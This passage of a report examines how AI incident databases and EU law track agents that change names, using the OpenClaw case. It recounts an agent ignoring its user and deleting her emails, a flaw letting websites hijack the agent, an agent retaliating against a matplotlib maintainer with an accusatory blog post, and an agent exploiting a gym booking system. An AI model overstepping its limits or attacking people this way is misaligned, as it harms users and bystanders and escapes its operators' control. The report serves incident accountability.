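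A different problem is that two of the OECD's entries appear to overlap. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes how the agent ignored Summer Yue's commands and deleted hundreds of her emails. Five days later, OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) combined deleted emails with lost hard drive data and a flaw that let websites hijack the agent. Someone who treats each entry as one event will probably count the deletion of Yue's emails twice. The AI Incident Database's title for her case uses the phrase "tried to delete", so the two databases also differ on the outcome.

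Separately from its monitor, the OECD has published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which sets out 29 criteria so that countries can report incidents in the same way. Two countries using the framework could still enter the same product under different names unless they also agree on where to record aliases.

ATLAS handles the rename best, because each case has a number that doesn't depend on the title. MITRE's February summary calls the January case "Exposed OpenClaw Control Interfaces", although the agent was still named Clawdbot at the time. The catalogue entry, as republished in PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, keeps the old name in the title and adds "now OpenClaw" in the text. Both versions belong to case AML.CS0048, so readers can tell they describe the same event.

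AVID mentions the old names only in free text. AVID (2026) describes CVE-2026-25253, the browser app flaw, as affecting "OpenClaw (aka clawdbot or Moltbot)", but the field for the affected system contains only "OpenClaw". The other record spells it "openclaw", so case-sensitive software would treat them as two systems. Both records also give the product's name as developer and deployer, so neither identifies the people who run the agent.

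These rules would keep a renamed agent's incidents together:

1. Record the name in use on the day of the event and add the current name beside it, as in a software inventory.
2. Add an identifier that survives a rename, such as GitHub's number for the repository, along with the exact package name and version.
3. Search for every former name before opening a new record.
4. Keep the product, its developer and its operator in separate fields. If one is unknown, leave it empty rather than copying the product's name into it.
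5. Merge two entries only after checking that they are the same product.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun used the GitHub account `crabby-rathbun` to propose a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code. He had also set the task aside to help beginners learn. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

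On 12 February Willison wrote that the agent seemed to be running on OpenClaw, but nobody knew who owned the agent. He thought an OpenClaw agent could have written the post by itself, but that a person could also easily have told it to.

Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the operator later came forward anonymously. The operator described running an OpenClaw agent on a virtual machine with its own accounts and switching between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it beforehand, and that their usual instructions were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

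| Fact | Known on 12 February | Known after the operator's account | Would a stable product identifier supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | OpenClaw, judging by the agent's own account of itself | OpenClaw, according to the operator | Yes |
| Version | No | No | Yes, if it included the version |
| Personality file, `SOUL.md` | No | A copy, which may be incomplete or invented | No |
| Model | No | Several, none of them named | No |
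| Operator | No | An anonymous person | No |
| Whether a person ordered the attack | No | Disputed | No |

The renames hardly mattered here, because the agent had been called OpenClaw for almost two weeks and people recognised it. A stable product identifier would therefore have added little except the version. Investigators did not know who ran this particular copy, which model wrote the post or what instructions it had received.

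Shambaugh tried to answer the last question from the agent's public activity. He found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instructions or approval for the attack, a 20% chance that an operator had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are the estimates of the attack's target, but he published the activity data so that others could check it. The data can't settle the question because the operator could have sent private messages throughout those 59 hours. The agent's full logs would be much better evidence.

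Someone could also have falsely claimed to own the agent. Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh asked anyone claiming ownership to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove control of the account without revealing a name. He also asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that the public record would survive.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) still said in June that the operator and model "were not identified". This is fair, since the operator never gave a name, and the record links to Shambaugh's post about them. The other fields are less helpful. They list MJ Rathbun as both an AI system and one of its own deployers, and Moltbook as a developer, although the only reported connection is that the agent spent some time there early on.

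Incidents are easier to record and attribute when the agent's user is known. In an April case, an agent found a weakness in a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list. The AI Incident Database lists the agent's user, Andrew Bird, its model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its software, OpenClaw.

### Legal responsibility under a new brand

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that puts its name or trademark on a high-risk AI system already on the market becomes its provider, the party with most of the legal duties. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants or assess people for loans. The original provider normally has to cooperate and hand over the necessary information. The two companies can divide these duties differently by contract.

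Most people use OpenClaw as a personal assistant, which wouldn't normally make it high-risk. But a company that sold it under a new brand as a tool for choosing job applicants would have to meet the high-risk rules. A July 2026 amendment postponed those rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Providers of many high-risk systems will also have to register them in an EU database. Each entry must include the system's trade name and any "additional unambiguous reference" that allows people to identify and trace it. A reference that stays the same after a rename would work well for this, but the Act doesn't expressly require the reference to be stable. If a provider used the product name as the reference, renaming the product would change the reference too.

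The Cyber Resilience Act applies to more agents, because it covers most software sold in the EU, whether or not it is high-risk. Anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name counts as its manufacturer, even if the product is free of charge. An importer or distributor that sells someone else's product under its own brand takes on the same duties. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. This duty also covers products already on the market, so a manufacturer can't escape it by renaming its product. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

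Free open-source projects have exemptions under both laws, but they don't extend to every company that builds a business on the code.

| Situation | AI Act's high-risk rules | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| A company renames its own product | It remains the provider and updates the registration | It remains the manufacturer |
| A company sells another firm's product under its own brand | It becomes the provider | It becomes the manufacturer |
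| A volunteer publishes a free fork with no commercial activity | They apply only if someone markets the fork or puts it into service for a high-risk use | It doesn't apply |
| A foundation supports open-source software that companies use commercially | The same | The foundation may have lighter duties as a "steward", without fines |

OpenClaw's foundation could fall into the last row, depending on how it is set up and whether it sells anything. Neither law would have identified MJ Rathbun's operator, because both mainly regulate companies that supply or use AI commercially, and the operator was apparently a private person running free software.

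### Proposals for lasting agent identifiers

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues address the gap in the matplotlib case by proposing identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as one chat session or one running agent. Anyone dealing with an instance could look up information linked to its identifier, and an investigator could find out whom to contact after an incident. They think identifiers are most worthwhile where an agent can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people.

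With such an identifier, Shambaugh could have reported the agent to whoever issued it, and the issuer could have contacted the operator the same day. The identifier would work whatever the software was called, because it is tied to the running copy. People keeping a record of past incidents could also use it to distinguish a problem with one badly configured agent from a fault in every copy of OpenClaw.

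The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began with a narrower problem, mainly concerning AI agents that companies run themselves. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how companies could adapt existing login standards to give each agent its own identity and limited permissions. This would help a company find out which of its agents deleted a file, but it wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, because he had no access to the operator's systems.

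| Identifier | What it identifies | After a product rename | Use in the matplotlib case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub repository number | A project's code | Stays the same | Would confirm the software, if the agent reported it |
| Signed web requests, as in Web Bot Auth | The operator's domain | Stays the same if the domain does | Would help only if the operator signed requests and used a traceable domain |
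| Instance identifier, as Chan and colleagues propose | One running agent | Stays the same | Could lead to the operator through the issuer |
| Company-issued identity, as in NIST's paper | An agent within an organisation | Depends on the company's system | None, since a private person ran the agent |

### Medical device numbers

The EU's numbering system for medical devices accounts for name changes. A device has a product number, called the UDI-DI, and a production number that can contain its batch, serial number or software version. If the manufacturer changes the trade name, it has to assign a new product number, because the old one could lead people to the wrong device.

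A third number, the Basic UDI-DI, groups devices with the same purpose, risk class and essential design, and appears in certificates and other official documents. A manufacturer can therefore rename a device and give it a new product number while keeping the same group number. Under a similar system, Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw would have had three product numbers but one group number, and searching for the group number would have found incidents recorded under all three names.

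The rules for medical software also require a new product number when a change introduces new algorithms or affects the software's original performance or safety, even if the name stays the same. A small fix needs only a new production number. A similar rule would have given the rebuilt Cursor app a new product number even if its brand had not changed.

This works for medical devices because a manufacturer can't legally sell most of them in the EU without the numbers. Open-source agents have no such checkpoint, because nobody has to approve a fork before people run it. A numbering system for agents would also need to record which agent a fork came from, so investigators could check whether both had the same fault.

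### Privacy, cost and unregistered operators

A public register of operators would reveal who uses which agent and perhaps what for, and could expose people to harassment. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic but chose not to publish them, because he didn't want a "witch hunt". The issuer could instead keep the operator's name private, forward messages and disclose the name only when the law requires it. But the issuer would hold a list that attackers could steal and governments could demand.

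The cost depends mainly on how much the issuer checks. Software can generate a random number for each installation at almost no cost, but the number can't identify an operator if nobody knows who received it. Verifying every operator's identity would be expensive, and a volunteer project like the early OpenClaw could hardly have paid for it. It makes more sense to start with agents that can move money or publish under their own accounts, and to exempt private experiments.

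Operators who don't register are the hardest problem. The hackers who attacked Taiwan's government would not have applied for an identifier, and anyone who can edit open-source code can remove one. Websites could restrict unregistered agents, for example by letting them read a project but not comment on it. But an agent can use an account that looks like a person's, and a website would have to recognise it as an agent before it could ask for an identifier.

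Incident databases will have to work with missing information for a long time. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the developer is unknown in almost half of the incidents it covers. Renames probably explain very little of this, since many reports never identify the AI system. But when a report does name the system, an editor can add the product's other names in a few minutes, without waiting for a new identifier scheme.
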